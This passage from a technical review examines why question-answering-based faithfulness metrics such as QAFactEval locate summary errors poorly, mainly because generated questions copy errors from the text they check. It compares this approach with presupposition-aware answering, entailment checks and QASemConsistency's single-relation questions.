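On these summaries, QAFactEval had a span F1 of 0.09, with a precision of 0.07 and a recall of 0.10. ChatGPT, when prompted to list unsupported spans and then check them, scored 0.31 to 0.33. This agrees with the earlier finding that QAFactEval is bad at locating errors. One important difference between the studies is that Ferracane and colleagues flagged a span only if QAFactEval classified its question as unanswerable. Under that rule, "2015" in the Osei output would not be flagged, because the source answers the question with "2012". The rule therefore misses direct contradictions that the metric's normal comparison of answers could catch.

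QAFactEval also failed on whole texts in this study, with a balanced accuracy of 39.8% on the summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca, which is worse than guessing. QuestEval's was 49.5%. Because neither metric judged whole texts well, the study can't show whether a metric that does would also judge spans well.

Later work suggests that the word search was a weak baseline. Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, tried a similar method on language models' answers to factual questions, flagging every token that did not appear in retrieved Wikipedia passages. They scored each method by dividing the amount of text that both it and the human annotators marked by the amount that either marked. In English, the word search scored 0.36. Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with two examples and the same kind of passages, scored 0.57, and it scored 0.40 even without passages. Retrieval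 sometimes missed the relevant facts, which would hurt a word search in particular, but the gap is large.

Most recent comparisons leave QA-based metrics out or don't test them on spans. *TofuEval* (2024) ran QAFactEval on language models' summaries of dialogue but scored it only on whole summaries and sentences. *Enoki* (2026) and *SIRIN* (2026) compare methods for locating hallucinated spans, such as trained detectors and prompted language models, but neither includes a metric that generates questions. *LongSumEval* (2026) rebuilt the question-answering method with large language models, but it averages the answers into one consistency score for the whole summary, so it has no results for individual spans.

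## Why questions copy errors from the text they check

QA-based metrics flagged so many correct spans that looking up each word in the article worked better. Kamoi and colleagues trace much of this failure to how the metrics generate questions. A question about a correct span often repeats an error from elsewhere in the output, so the source may not contain an answer.

### From a wrong detail to a wrong flag

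The argument has five steps.

1. To check a span, a metric needs a question that has the span as its answer. The question can't contain the span, so it has to identify it through other details.
2. Those details come from the output, because the question generator receives only the output and the span.
3. If the output is unfaithful, some of its details are wrong. The generator has no way to avoid them, because the metric has not checked anything yet.
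4. A question with a wrong detail describes something that is not in the source. A good answering model therefore finds no answer there.
5. The metric gives the span a low score and flags it, although the span is correct and the error is in the question.

In Kamoi and colleagues' main example, a collector writes about exhibiting 5,000 of their 25,000 matchbox labels. A model summarises this as "For the past 15 years, I have been collecting matchbox labels." The article does not give the length of time, so the 15 years are an extrinsic error. To check that span, the metric generates "Since when have I been collecting labels?" The article has no answer, and the metric correctly flags the span. To check "matchbox labels", it generates "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" This question repeats the error, so the article has no answer to it either, and the metric wrongly flags "matchbox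 labels".

The filter for badly written questions misses the problem because it answers each question from the summary, where the answer to the second question is "matchbox labels", as expected.

The generator copied the 15 years from the summary. A better model could avoid a mistake of the generator's own, such as writing "What have they collected?" with the wrong pronoun, but it would probably still copy the 15 years because the summary states it as a fact. Kamoi and colleagues therefore treat these inherited errors separately from the generator's own. The same problem could affect newer metrics such as *LongSumEval*, which still generates its questions from the summary.

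### Questions with false presuppositions

Philosophers call this kind of breakdown presupposition failure. The standard example is "The King of France is bald", said when France has no king. Bertrand Russell held that the sentence is false, but P. F. Strawson argued in 1950 that it is neither true nor false, because it presupposes a king who does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives a definition based on Strawson's view, in which one sentence presupposes another if the first can be true or false only when the second is true.

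Questions have presuppositions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* cites Belnap and Steel's 1976 definition that a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when the statement is true. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the country had exactly one president that year. "Where did Dr Osei open a clinic in 2015?" presupposes that Dr Osei opened a clinic somewhere in 2015. For faithfulness, "supported by the source" replaces "true" in the definition. The 15 years in the matchbox summary might be true, but the question still fails because the article does not mention them.

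A person who knew the Osei source could reply, "In Leeds, but it was 2012." This reply would confirm "Leeds" and show that the date is wrong. It is partly what philosophers call a corrective answer, one that denies a presupposition of the question. The answering models in QuestEval and QAFactEval can return only an answer or "unanswerable". An "unanswerable" result means something in the question does not fit the source, but the metric counts it against the candidate span, the one detail the question leaves out.

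Replacing the answering model with people would not necessarily help. Kamoi and colleagues considered doing so, but found that answering was ill-defined when a question contained an extrinsic error.

However, a question with a false presupposition can still get a sensible answer. Yablo's *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* discusses an example of Strawson's in which someone says that the United States "Chamber of Deputies" has members from two major parties. No body has that title, but listeners can tell which body the speaker means, and the remark seems true. An answering model might likewise ignore the wrong year and return "Leeds", since the source mentions only one clinic. Step 4 of the argument therefore describes a tendency, and its strength has to be measured from data.

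### The Osei output with long questions

The table below uses longer questions, each of which asks about one detail of the Osei output and includes all the others. It assumes that the answering model rejects any question with a false presupposition.

| Candidate span | Question | Answer from the source | Score | Is the span wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Osei | Who opened a 40-bed clinic in Leeds in 2015? | unanswerable | 0 | no |
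| a 40-bed clinic | What did Dr Osei open in Leeds in 2015? | unanswerable | 0 | no |
| Leeds | Where did Dr Osei open a 40-bed clinic in 2015? | unanswerable | 0 | no |
| 2015 | When did Dr Osei open a 40-bed clinic in Leeds? | 2012 | 0 | yes |

The mean score is 0, so the metric correctly rejects the text. But it flags all four spans, though only one is wrong. Precision is 0.25 and recall is 1, which gives a span F1 of 2 × 0.25 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.40. The earlier, shorter questions didn't contain the wrong year, and with them the metric flagged only "2015", for a span F1 of 1.

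Each question leaves out the span it tests but keeps the text around it. If an output contains just one error, only the question that tests the wrong span is free of that error. The questions that test correct spans are faulty because they repeat it.

### Why whole-text verdicts survive

Suppose an output has n candidate spans, of which k are wrong. Another m spans are correct but score 0 because their questions inherited an error. If the metric makes no other mistakes, its whole-text score is

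y = (n − k − m) / n

A faithful output has no errors for questions to copy, so k and m are both 0 and the score is 1. In an unfaithful output, a larger m lowers a score that should be low anyway. Copied errors therefore make unfaithful outputs easier to tell from faithful ones.

The effect on localisation is the opposite. The metric flags k + m spans, of which k are wrong, so

precision = k / (k + m), recall = 1, and span F1 = 2k / (2k + m)

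If an output has 20 candidate spans and one error, and no other question inherits that error, it scores 0.95, close to the score of a faithful text. If ten questions about correct spans inherit the error, the score drops to 0.45 and the text clearly fails. But the span F1 falls from 1 to 0.17, because ten of the eleven flagged spans are correct.

When a question copies an error from the output, it can expose a mistake that the metric would otherwise miss. Suppose an output wrongly said that Dr Osei "closed" a clinic in Leeds in 2012. Every name, place and date would be correct, and the metric never tests verbs as answers. But the question "Where did Dr Osei close a clinic in 2012?" repeats the wrong verb, so it has no answer in the source. The low score would correctly mark the text as unfaithful, even though the answer being tested, "Leeds", is correct.

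Only a yes-or-no verdict benefits in this way. If readers took the score as the share of the text that is correct, the long questions would lead them to conclude that nothing in the Osei output is correct, even though three of its four candidate spans are.

Whole-text tests may therefore favour designs that locate errors badly. Fabbri and colleagues chose QAFactEval's components for their accuracy on whole texts. Using long questions and scoring unanswerable ones as 0 both raised that accuracy, but they also make an inherited error more likely to cause a correct span to fail. In another of their tests, a version of the metric that scored only whether the source could answer each question still reached a balanced accuracy of 73.3%, compared with 77.5% for the full version. Much of the metric's accuracy on whole texts thus comes from detecting that some questions don't fit the source, which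 by itself does not show which detail is wrong.

### How often questions inherit errors

Kamoi and colleagues counted a question as inheriting an error if it copied at least one token that annotators had marked as unfaithful. The table gives the percentage of such questions for unfaithful summaries only, since the others have no errors to copy.

| Metric | Error in the question | GD21 | CLIFF, CNN/DailyMail | CLIFF, XSum |
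|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | at least one extrinsic error | 19.2 | 9.1 | 44.8 |
| QuestEval | only intrinsic errors | 25.7 | 17.3 | 3.6 |
| QuestEval | any inherited error | 44.9 | 26.4 | 48.4 |
| QAFactEval | at least one extrinsic error | 39.1 | 11.1 | 93.1 |
| QAFactEval | only intrinsic errors | 48.9 | 34.2 | 6.0 |
| QAFactEval | any inherited error | 88.0 | 45.3 | 99.1 |

Inherited errors are very common, especially in QAFactEval, whose questions are longer. On the XSum part of CLIFF, almost every question it generated from an unfaithful summary contained an error. These summaries are single sentences in which, on average, about two of about five candidate spans are wrong, so a long question is very likely to include one. The rates are lower on CNN/DailyMail, probably because those summaries have several sentences, and a question about one sentence doesn't have to copy an error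 from another.

The definition is broad, however, and includes questions that copy only a marked preposition, which may do no harm. In CLIFF, the extrinsic errors also include true details missing from the article, such as the first name in "Wayne Rooney". A question that used the full name would count as inheriting an error, but an answering model would have little trouble identifying Rooney.

### What happens to the correct spans

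If the explanation is right, correct spans should pass less often when their questions contain inherited errors. Kamoi and colleagues measured this for correct spans in faithful and unfaithful summaries together, and the table gives the percentage that the metrics accepted.

| Metric | Error in the question | GD21 | CLIFF, CNN/DailyMail | CLIFF, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | at least one extrinsic error | 3.1 | 93.9 | 30.5 |
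| QuestEval | only intrinsic errors | 9.3 | 97.3 | 50.0 |
| QuestEval | none | 15.5 | 98.7 | 56.0 |
| QAFactEval | at least one extrinsic error | 7.7 | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| QAFactEval | only intrinsic errors | 29.2 | 82.0 | 40.0 |
| QAFactEval | none | 29.3 | 92.8 | 65.4 |

On all three datasets, both metrics wrongly flagged correct spans least often when the question had no inherited error. The difference was clearest on CNN/DailyMail, where the rate was almost five times as high when the question contained an inherited extrinsic error, rising from 7.2% to 34.6% for QAFactEval and from 1.3% to 6.1% for QuestEval. QAFactEval also located errors better in the half of the CNN/DailyMail summaries with the lower error rate, where questions have fewer errors to copy.

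But the same table shows that inherited errors can't be the whole cause. On GD21, QAFactEval accepted only 29.3% of correct spans when their questions had no inherited error, and 7.7% when they had an extrinsic one. On the XSum part of CLIFF, an extrinsic error made almost no difference to QAFactEval, which accepted 63.8% of correct spans with one and 65.4% without. The answering model apparently often found the right answer despite the unsupported detail, as it could with "Wayne Rooney".

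Even these differences may overstate the effect, because questions with inherited errors come only from unfaithful summaries, while many of the questions without them come from faithful ones. For QAFactEval on the XSum part of CLIFF, nearly all the questions without inherited errors come from faithful summaries. If faithful summaries stay closer to the article's wording, their spans may be easier to confirm for that reason alone.

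Even on CNN/DailyMail, inherited errors directly explain only roughly one in five wrong flags. QAFactEval had about ten questions per summary, or 1,500 in total. Around 230 of these came from the 23 unfaithful summaries, and about 105 of the 230 had inherited an error. At the rates in the table, those 105 questions would produce about 23 wrong flags, while the other 1,400 would produce about 100. This estimate assumes that faithful and unfaithful summaries have equally many questions, and it ignores the few questions about spans that really are wrong.

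### The effect of the threshold

Part of the remaining failure comes from choosing thresholds to maximise F1 on the validation data. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that when scores carry no information, flagging everything maximises expected F1, however rare the errors are.

Suppose that 10 of 100 spans are wrong and a detector flags spans at random. If it flags 10, it finds one error on average, for an F1 of 0.10. If it flags 50, it finds five, for an F1 of 0.17. If it flags all 100, it finds all ten, for an F1 of 0.18. Precision is 0.10 each time, so F1 rises with recall.

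Lipton and colleagues showed that when scores are accurate probabilities of error, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the highest achievable F1. QAFactEval's span F1 on GD21 was 0.21. If its scores were converted to such probabilities, the threshold would be about 10.5%. Since 9.9% of all spans in GD21 are wrong, a span only slightly more likely than average to be wrong would be flagged. On CNN/DailyMail, where the F1 was 0.13, the threshold would be 6.5%, more than three times the average error rate of 1.9%. This is only approximate, but it helps explain why so few correct spans passed on GD21 and so many on CNN/DailyMail. Because the threshold depends on the dataset, acceptance rates can be compared within a dataset but not between datasets.

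Inherited errors may also make the scores less informative, which would push the best threshold towards flagging more spans, including some whose questions are sound.

A different threshold would change the number of wrong flags, but it could not correct scores that are in the wrong order. In a small example from Fabbri and colleagues, the Knicks beat the Rockets in the source but beat the Bucks in the summary. When asked who the Knicks beat, the answering model returns "the Rockets", which scores 0.20 for similarity to "the Bucks". If the metric then checked "the Knicks" by generating "Who beat the Bucks?", the source would have no answer. The correct span would score 0, less than the wrong one, so any threshold that flagged "the Bucks" would also flag "the Knicks".

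### Errors in comparing and finding answers

A sound question can still lead to a wrong flag if the metric marks a correct answer as wrong. *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch and Roth, 2022) gives the example of one text that mentions "emergency responders" where another has "paramedics". Exact matching and word F1 both score this pair 0. BERTScore, which compares the words' representations in a language model, gives it 0.20. LERC, a trained comparison model, gives it 0.62, and QAFactEval uses an improved version of LERC.

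They then marked by hand whether the two answers in each of 200 pairs from FEQA meant the same thing. Word F1 classified 91.0% of the pairs correctly and LERC 88.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. BERTScore classified 82.5% correctly and exact matching 76.0%. Word F1 did well because the summaries copied much of their wording from the articles. Even so, an error rate of around 10% matters for localisation. In a summary with ten questions, about one comparison would be wrong, and many unfaithful summaries contain only about one real error.

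Better comparison did not reliably improve whole-text scores. FEQA's correlation with human ratings of faithfulness was 0.20 with word F1 and 0.18 with LERC.

The answering model can also fail to find an answer that is there. Fabbri and colleagues describe an article about the last tour of the rock band Twisted Sister, which mentions two extra shows. The summary correctly says, "The band will perform two shows." To check "the band", QAFactEval generated the question "Who will perform two shows?" The question contains no error, but the answering model classified it as unanswerable, so the correct span scored 0. When forced to answer, the model returned "Twisted Sister", which scored 0.80. The researchers suggest that the question may have been too general or the article too noisy.

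## Whether better questions or better models solve the problem

Shorter questions are less likely to copy errors from the output because they contain fewer details. But they may also be under-specified, meaning that they have so little detail that the source contains several right answers.

### Shorter questions

Kamoi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a news article reporting that bad weather hit Norfolk and Lincolnshire, and that 50mm of rain fell in Cambridgeshire in an hour. According to a model's summary, heavy rain caused flash floods in Cambridgeshire early on Friday. The place is correct, but whether a question-answering metric marks it as correct depends on the question asked.

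| Question | Answer from the source | Verdict on "Cambridgeshire" |
|---|---|---|
| Where was there heavy rain? | Norfolk and Lincolnshire | wrongly flagged |
| Where has heavy rain caused flash flooding? | Cambridgeshire | correctly accepted |
| Where has heavy rain caused flash flooding in the early hours of Friday? | unanswerable | wrongly flagged |

The longest question fails because it copies an unsupported time from the summary. The shortest fails because the article mentions bad weather in several places. The filter for badly written questions can't catch the shortest one because it answers the question from the summary, where Cambridgeshire is the only place mentioned. A better answering model wouldn't help much either, since "Norfolk and Lincolnshire" is a reasonable answer.

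A question's length matters, but so does which details it keeps. Suppose the Osei source also said that Dr Osei opened a ten-bed clinic in York in 2015. "Where did Dr Osei open a clinic?" would then have two answers in the source. Adding the year from the output would make the answer York, so the metric would flag "Leeds". Adding the number of beds instead would give the right answer, Leeds. But the question generator receives only the output, in which the year and the number of beds look equally reliable. Choosing the right detail would require already knowing that the year is wrong, which is the kind of error the metric is meant to detect.

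Kamoi and colleagues tested two metrics, QuestEval and QAFactEval. QuestEval's questions were 28% to 38% shorter on average, depending on the dataset, but it was slightly worse at locating errors. This is weak evidence against short questions, because the metrics also differ in their other components.

### Questions written by people

A cleaner test changes only the questions. Kamoi and colleagues wrote 2,186 questions by hand for 793 candidate spans in 150 summaries from CLIFF, 120 from XSum and 30 from CNN/DailyMail. Errors are rare in the CNN/DailyMail summaries, so the researchers chose only unfaithful ones from that set.

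They wrote questions of different lengths for each span. The shortest had just enough detail for a person to identify the span in the summary, the longest included as much of the summary as was reasonable, and others fell in between. For example, one summary reported that the government had given a £3m boost to plans for a new hospital in Somerset. The shortest question for the span "a new hospital" was "What does the plan propose to build?", and the longest also mentioned the £3m and the government. QAFactEval's own question was garbled, beginning "What plans to build in Somerset have been given".

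The researchers then ran QAFactEval with these questions in place of its own, keeping its answering model and its method of comparing answers. As expected, longer questions inherited more errors. But the new questions located errors no better than the automatic ones at any of the three lengths, so fixing the grammar and controlling the length did not improve localization.

The experiment was small, because the researchers used half of the summaries to set thresholds. That left 75 for the test, only 15 of them from CNN/DailyMail. The experiment also provides little evidence about intermediate questions on CNN/DailyMail. That part had 737 questions for 323 spans, so if every span had a shortest and a longest question, only 91 were intermediate. When a span had no intermediate question, the researchers picked one of its other questions at random.

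### Choosing the best question with the answers in hand

Kamoi and colleagues also tried an oracle, a procedure that uses information a real metric would not have. For each correct span, it picked the question with the highest score, and for each wrong span, the question with the lowest. These questions located errors significantly better than QAFactEval's own. They infer that most spans have a question of the right length, but that no clear pattern identifies it.

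Part of the oracle's advantage would appear even if the questions were useless. If each span had three questions and every verdict were a coin toss, at least one verdict would be right for seven out of eight spans, and the oracle would always pick it. Kamoi and colleagues did not compare their oracle with random scores. Their oracle result gives an upper limit on what choosing among these questions could achieve, but it doesn't show how much of the gain a practical method could get.

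One practical method is to accept a span if any of its questions gets a matching answer. The metric would then accept "Cambridgeshire", because the middle question works, and still flag "2015" in the original Osei example, because the source doesn't contain that year. But if the source also mentioned the York clinic, "When did Dr Osei open a clinic?" could return "2015", and the metric would miss the error. Kamoi and colleagues did not test this rule, but they published their questions, so others could test it.

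### Questions generated from the source

Questions can also be generated from the source instead of the output, so that errors in the output can't influence them. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025) describes this option for machine translation, where a large language model writes questions from the original text or a trusted translation.

This moves the problem to the other text. "When did Dr Amara Osei open a clinic in Leeds?" works well, because the answer is "2012" in the source and "2015" in the output. But "Where did Dr Amara Osei open a clinic in 2012?" has no answer in the output, which mentions no opening that year, so the metric would again flag "Leeds" because of the wrong date.

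Questions based on the source also tend to miss additions. If the output added that a council grant paid for the clinic, no question about the source's content would cover the grant. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* points out that covering every possible error could require unmanageably many questions.

### Answering models that correct the question

A more capable answering model could correct a faulty question as a person would. Asked "Where did Dr Osei open a 40-bed clinic in 2015?", it could reply "Leeds, but the source gives 2012." A metric designed for such replies could accept "Leeds" and flag "2015". The questions about Dr Osei and the clinic would repeat the wrong year and produce the same correction, so the metric could use them to locate the error, which would no longer spoil its verdicts on the other spans.

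The closest early system appears in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021). The system turns the question in the title into the presupposition "Some linguist invented the lightbulb" and uses an entailment check to test this against a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the presupposition, the system gives that as the reason the question has no answer. People preferred such explanations to a bare "unanswerable". Of 162 presuppositions the system generated, 134 (83%) were valid, but adding presuppositions to an existing question-answering model improved its results only modestly.

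These explanations would be too coarse to locate most errors. For the Osei question, the presupposition would be "Dr Osei opened a 40-bed clinic somewhere in 2015". The source doesn't support that statement, but the failed check doesn't show whether the doctor, the number of beds or the year is wrong.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, diagnose errors more finely by splitting a question into small factual statements and checking each one. Their method checks facts about the world, but the same steps would work with a source. "The clinic has 40 beds" would pass and "Dr Osei opened the clinic in 2015" would fail, which would locate the error. However, a program could extract the same statements directly from the output, which would make the question unnecessary.

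### How well models notice false presuppositions

Models often miss false presuppositions, and they are worse at explaining them. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) contains about 8,400 questions from Reddit, 25% of which have a false presupposition. The models tested on it were moderately good at detecting explicit false presuppositions but struggled to detect implicit ones and to explain what was wrong. *I Could've Asked That* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3 detected questionable assumptions only slightly better than guessing on (QA)², a 2023 collection of search-engine questions.

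Zhao and colleagues' own test is closer to what a metric needs, because the models had a document to check. The models had to detect questions that the document could not answer and rewrite them so it could. GPT-4 detected these questions with an average F1 of up to 0.68, but it rewrote only 26% successfully. In 62% of the failed rewrites across all models, the model had only rephrased or repeated the question, leaving its bad assumption in place. The test was deliberately hard, since three of its six datasets contained only questions that had confused GPT-4 during construction.

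Newer models do better, though not reliably. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), the best model rejected 84% of false presuppositions, while a Mistral model accepted 92% of them. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2% to 11%, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. Those models relied on their own knowledge, and some prompts demanded an article supporting the claim. A metric would supply the source and wouldn't demand support for the claim, so its error rate could be much lower.

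A metric also needs a model that accepts true presuppositions. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), Wang, Shwartz and Gonen found that methods which caught more false presuppositions also tended to reject more true ones. They traced this to the fact-checking step by giving models a correct list of each question's presuppositions and having them judge each one true or false. With all the collected passages as evidence, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 95% of the false presuppositions in one set of general questions but accepted 66% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 98% of the false ones and accepted 25% of the true ones. *IRB* (2026) found that Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-R1 appeared good at detecting false premises only because they tended to label any question as having one.

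If a metric's answering model rejected a third of true presuppositions, the metric would flag many correct details, as QuestEval and QAFactEval already do. But the problem is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the collected passages did not always contain evidence for the true presuppositions, and a faithfulness metric should reject unsupported statements.

### No test on marked spans

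Nobody appears to have tested a QA-based metric with an answering model of this kind on marked spans. The comparisons of span detectors by Huang and Lane and in *SOPO* include no method that generates questions, and neither do other recent ones. *AskQE* (2025) uses questions to evaluate translations, but at the level of whole sentences.

The system in *Hallucination Detectives at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir, 2025) comes close to a real test but isn't one, because it uses the user's question only to collect evidence, not to judge the spans. It prompts GPT-4 for background information on the question, splits the chatbot's answer into parts, such as who did something and when, and runs an entailment check on each part. In English, its overlap with human marking was 0.358, about the same as the 0.36 that Kobus and colleagues got with a word search in the same competition.

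The repair is therefore untested. A model that can find the wrong detail in a question can probably find it in the output too, so a question-based metric would need to beat direct prompting to justify its extra steps. In the *SOPO* comparison, OpenAI's o3 model had a span F1 of 0.52 when prompted to mark unsupported text directly.

### The case for entailment checks

Kamoi and colleagues advise designers to use entailment checks instead. They argue that the most successful QA-based metrics already approximate entailment checks. Long questions work best for whole-text scores, and a long question and its expected answer together contain nearly everything in the sentence. "Where did Dr Osei open a 40-bed clinic in 2015?" and "Leeds" together restate the whole Osei output. Checking whether the source gives that answer is close to checking whether it entails the output, but it also requires comparing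 answers, and that comparison can go wrong. Since the questions don't locate errors reliably either, the researchers see no structural advantage in using them.

Entailment checks also have an advantage with short statements. "There was heavy rain in Cambridgeshire" follows from the weather article even though other places had bad weather too. The check only has to find support for the place named in the statement, whereas a model answering "Where was there heavy rain?" has to choose among several places. A yes-or-no question, such as "Was there heavy rain in Cambridgeshire?", would also avoid this problem.

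Checking short statements can still miss errors. If the source mentioned both the Leeds clinic of 2012 and the York clinic of 2015, it would support "Dr Osei opened a clinic in Leeds" and "Dr Osei opened a clinic in 2015". Both checks would pass, although the output wrongly dates the Leeds clinic to 2015. Designers who switch to entailment checks still have to decide how much detail each statement should contain.

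Experimental support for the advice is mixed. DAE, which checks entailment for each grammatical link, located errors better than both QA-based metrics, but a word search beat it on CNN/DailyMail. Questions may still be useful alongside entailment checks for scoring whole texts. *TRUE* got its best results by combining the two, and *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) describes QAFactEval as a complement to entailment-based evaluation.

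### Whether the problem is fundamental

Kamoi and colleagues call the problems "fundamental" and conclude that stronger models alone can't fix them. Their evidence supports this conclusion well for metrics that generate open questions from an unchecked output and accept only an answer or "unanswerable". Even carefully written questions did not help such a metric, and the Cambridgeshire example shows why no fixed length would suit every span.

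The conclusion is less certain for answering models. The experiment with human-written questions used QAFactEval's original answering model, so it did not test a better one. The argument that a better one would fail depends on the assumption that an ideal model returns "unanswerable" when a question contains an error, which would not hold for a model that corrected the question.

The conclusion also does not extend to every use of questions. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) argues that question-answer pairs restrict the kinds of error a checker can represent, but it makes the same objection to spans and small factual statements. Cattan and colleagues use questions that each cover one link between an event and one of its details, and their human annotators agreed closely on where the errors were.

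## Questions that each test one relation

Cattan and colleagues' checking method, QASemConsistency, uses questions that replace most of the output's details with words like "someone" and "something", so the questions repeat few of its errors. The method combines each question with its answer from the output to form one statement, then uses an entailment check to determine whether the source supports that statement. This check replaces the step in which a model answers the question from the source.

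### Relations written as questions

The questions are based on the predicates and arguments in a sentence. A predicate is a word for an event or state, usually a verb, and its arguments are the participants and circumstances, such as who acted, on what, where and when. A predicate-argument relation links one predicate to one argument, for example "opened" to "in 2015".

Neo-Davidsonian semantics, a logical notation that grew out of the philosopher Donald Davidson's work, makes these relations explicit. It treats a sentence as the claim that an event exists and has certain properties. The Osei output becomes

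∃e ( Opening(e) ∧ Agent(e, Dr Osei) ∧ Theme(e, a 40-bed clinic) ∧ Place(e, Leeds) ∧ Time(e, 2015) )

Here ∃e means "there is an event e", ∧ means "and", and the theme is the thing opened. Only the last part of the formula is wrong.

Labelling relations in this way traditionally took expert knowledge. The guides for the two best-known schemes, PropBank and FrameNet, are 89 and 119 pages long. *Question-Answer Driven Semantic Role Labeling* (He, Lewis and Zettlemoyer, 2015) replaced the technical labels with everyday questions and needed only five pages of instructions. In this scheme, QA-SRL, an annotator is given a sentence and one of its verbs, and writes questions from a template with seven fields: a question word, an auxiliary verb, a subject, the verb itself, an object, a preposition and a second object. Only the question word and the verb are required. The subject and object fields can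 contain placeholders such as "someone" and "something" but not names, and the answer must consist of words from the sentence.

Cattan and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Mary bought a book yesterday and gave it to John with a smile. For "bought", the questions are "Who bought something?" (Mary), "What did someone buy?" (a book) and "When did someone buy something?" (yesterday). For "gave", four more questions cover the giver, the recipient, the gift and the manner. The seven question-answer pairs correspond to the seven relations in the sentence's logical form.

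He and colleagues hired ten part-time annotators with no training in linguistics. On newspaper sentences that experts had labelled, the annotators' questions covered 86% of the experts' relations. Later researchers extended the format to nouns that describe events, such as "examination". *QASem Parsing* (2022) presents a model that generates the question-answer pairs. Cattan and colleagues trained a larger version of this model for their method.

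### Checking one relation at a time

Cattan and colleagues require each unit of checking to be minimal and readable. A unit is minimal if it can't be divided into smaller statements that could be checked separately, and readable if people without linguistic training can judge it. QAFactEval's long questions are readable but far from minimal. DAE checks grammatical links, which are close to minimal, but an annotator would have to understand grammatical labels to judge them.

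For the Osei output, the method would generate and check four pairs.

| Question | Answer from the output | Does the source support the pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Who opened something? | Dr Osei | yes |
| What did someone open? | a 40-bed clinic | yes |
| Where did someone open something? | in Leeds | yes |
| When did someone open something? | in 2015 | no |

The overall score is the share of supported pairs, which is 3/4 in this example, and the one unsupported pair is about the date. With long questions, all four details failed. When each question tests one relation, the year appears only as an answer, so an error in it can affect only its own pair.

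Questions this short would be badly under-specified if a model had to answer them, but the entailment check receives the answer too.

Every question still contains one detail from the output, the predicate. If the output said that Dr Osei "closed" the clinic, all four pairs would contain the wrong verb and fail. A reader who saw the failures grouped by verb could guess the cause, but the score would fall to 0 even though three of the four details were right.

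### The measles example

Cattan and colleagues compare methods on a summary from CLIFF, one of the datasets in the Kamoi test. The source article reports the death of a 25-year-old man, Gareth Colfer-Williams, during a measles epidemic in Swansea. Tests confirmed that he had measles, but a post-mortem could not establish whether it had killed him. An inquest was due to open the following Tuesday.

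The summary wrongly states that the man died of measles, that the inquest has already opened, and that the examination failed to establish how he caught the illness. The table gives the human verdicts on the summary's relations.

| Predicate | Question | Answer from the summary | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| died | Who died? | a man | yes |
| died | How did someone die? | from measles | no |
| got | Who got something? | a man | yes |
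| got | What did someone get? | measles | yes |
| opened | What has been opened? | an inquest into the death of a man | no |
| failed | What failed to do something? | a post-mortem examination | yes |
| failed | What did something fail to do? | to establish how he got the illness | no |
| establish | What didn't establish something? | a post-mortem examination | yes |
| establish | What didn't something establish? | how he got the illness | no |
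| examination | Who was examined? | a man who died of measles | yes |
| examination | When was someone examined? | post-mortem | yes |
| examination | Why was someone examined? | to establish how he got the illness | no |

The score is 7/12. Q², the older question-answering metric, generates five questions for the same summary and scores it 1/5. One question, "Who died of measles?", repeats the summary's mistake about the cause of death, so Q² flags "a man", although a man did die. Only "an inquest" passes, and its question assumes both that measles killed the man and that the inquest has opened. FActScore, which splits a text into short claims, also scores the summary 1/5.

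The benefit of these questions is that the pattern of failures separates the cause of death from the fact of the death. The higher score does not by itself show that the method is better, because nobody knows what share of this summary is correct. The score is higher partly because pairs such as "Who died? A man" are easy to satisfy, and it counts some mistakes more than once. The mistake about the purpose of the examination causes three of the five failures, because the phrase "how he got the illness" belongs to three predicates.

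### What human annotators made of it

Cattan and colleagues collected labels for 3,098 pairs. Of these, 693 came from 74 news summaries in CLIFF, 1,109 from biographies written by language models, and 1,296 from the answers of AI search engines, which the annotators checked against the cited web pages. Three trained crowd workers judged each pair, and the majority judgment became the label.

The workers first marked any answer phrase that the source neither mentioned nor implied, and every pair with that answer failed automatically. They then judged only the remaining pairs one by one. Marking these phrases first saved time and separated extrinsic errors from most intrinsic ones.

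Agreement among the workers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.67 for the search answers, 0.72 for the summaries and 0.79 for the biographies. CLIFF's original annotators, who marked wrong tokens, reached 0.35. Small, clear units probably explain some of this difference, but the tasks also differed. The workers judged ready-made pairs and did not have to decide where an error began or ended, and an annotator had already removed pairs that made no sense.

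Checking every relation also exposed errors that the original annotators had missed. The workers found unsupported pairs in ten summaries that CLIFF lists as fully supported. On inspection, seven of the ten did contain an error, two were open to interpretation, and one was the workers' mistake. In one of the seven, the article reported that the United States was suspending talks with Russia meant to sustain a ceasefire in Syria, but the summary described them as talks to broker one. The verb "broker" made the pair about why someone had suspended something unsupported.

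For 27% of the predicates, the source supported some pairs but not others. A single verdict on any of those events would have been wrong about some of its details. The percentage would be more informative if calculated only among predicates with at least one unsupported pair, since splitting up a fully correct event gains nothing. Cattan and colleagues don't report that figure, but it must be at least 27%.

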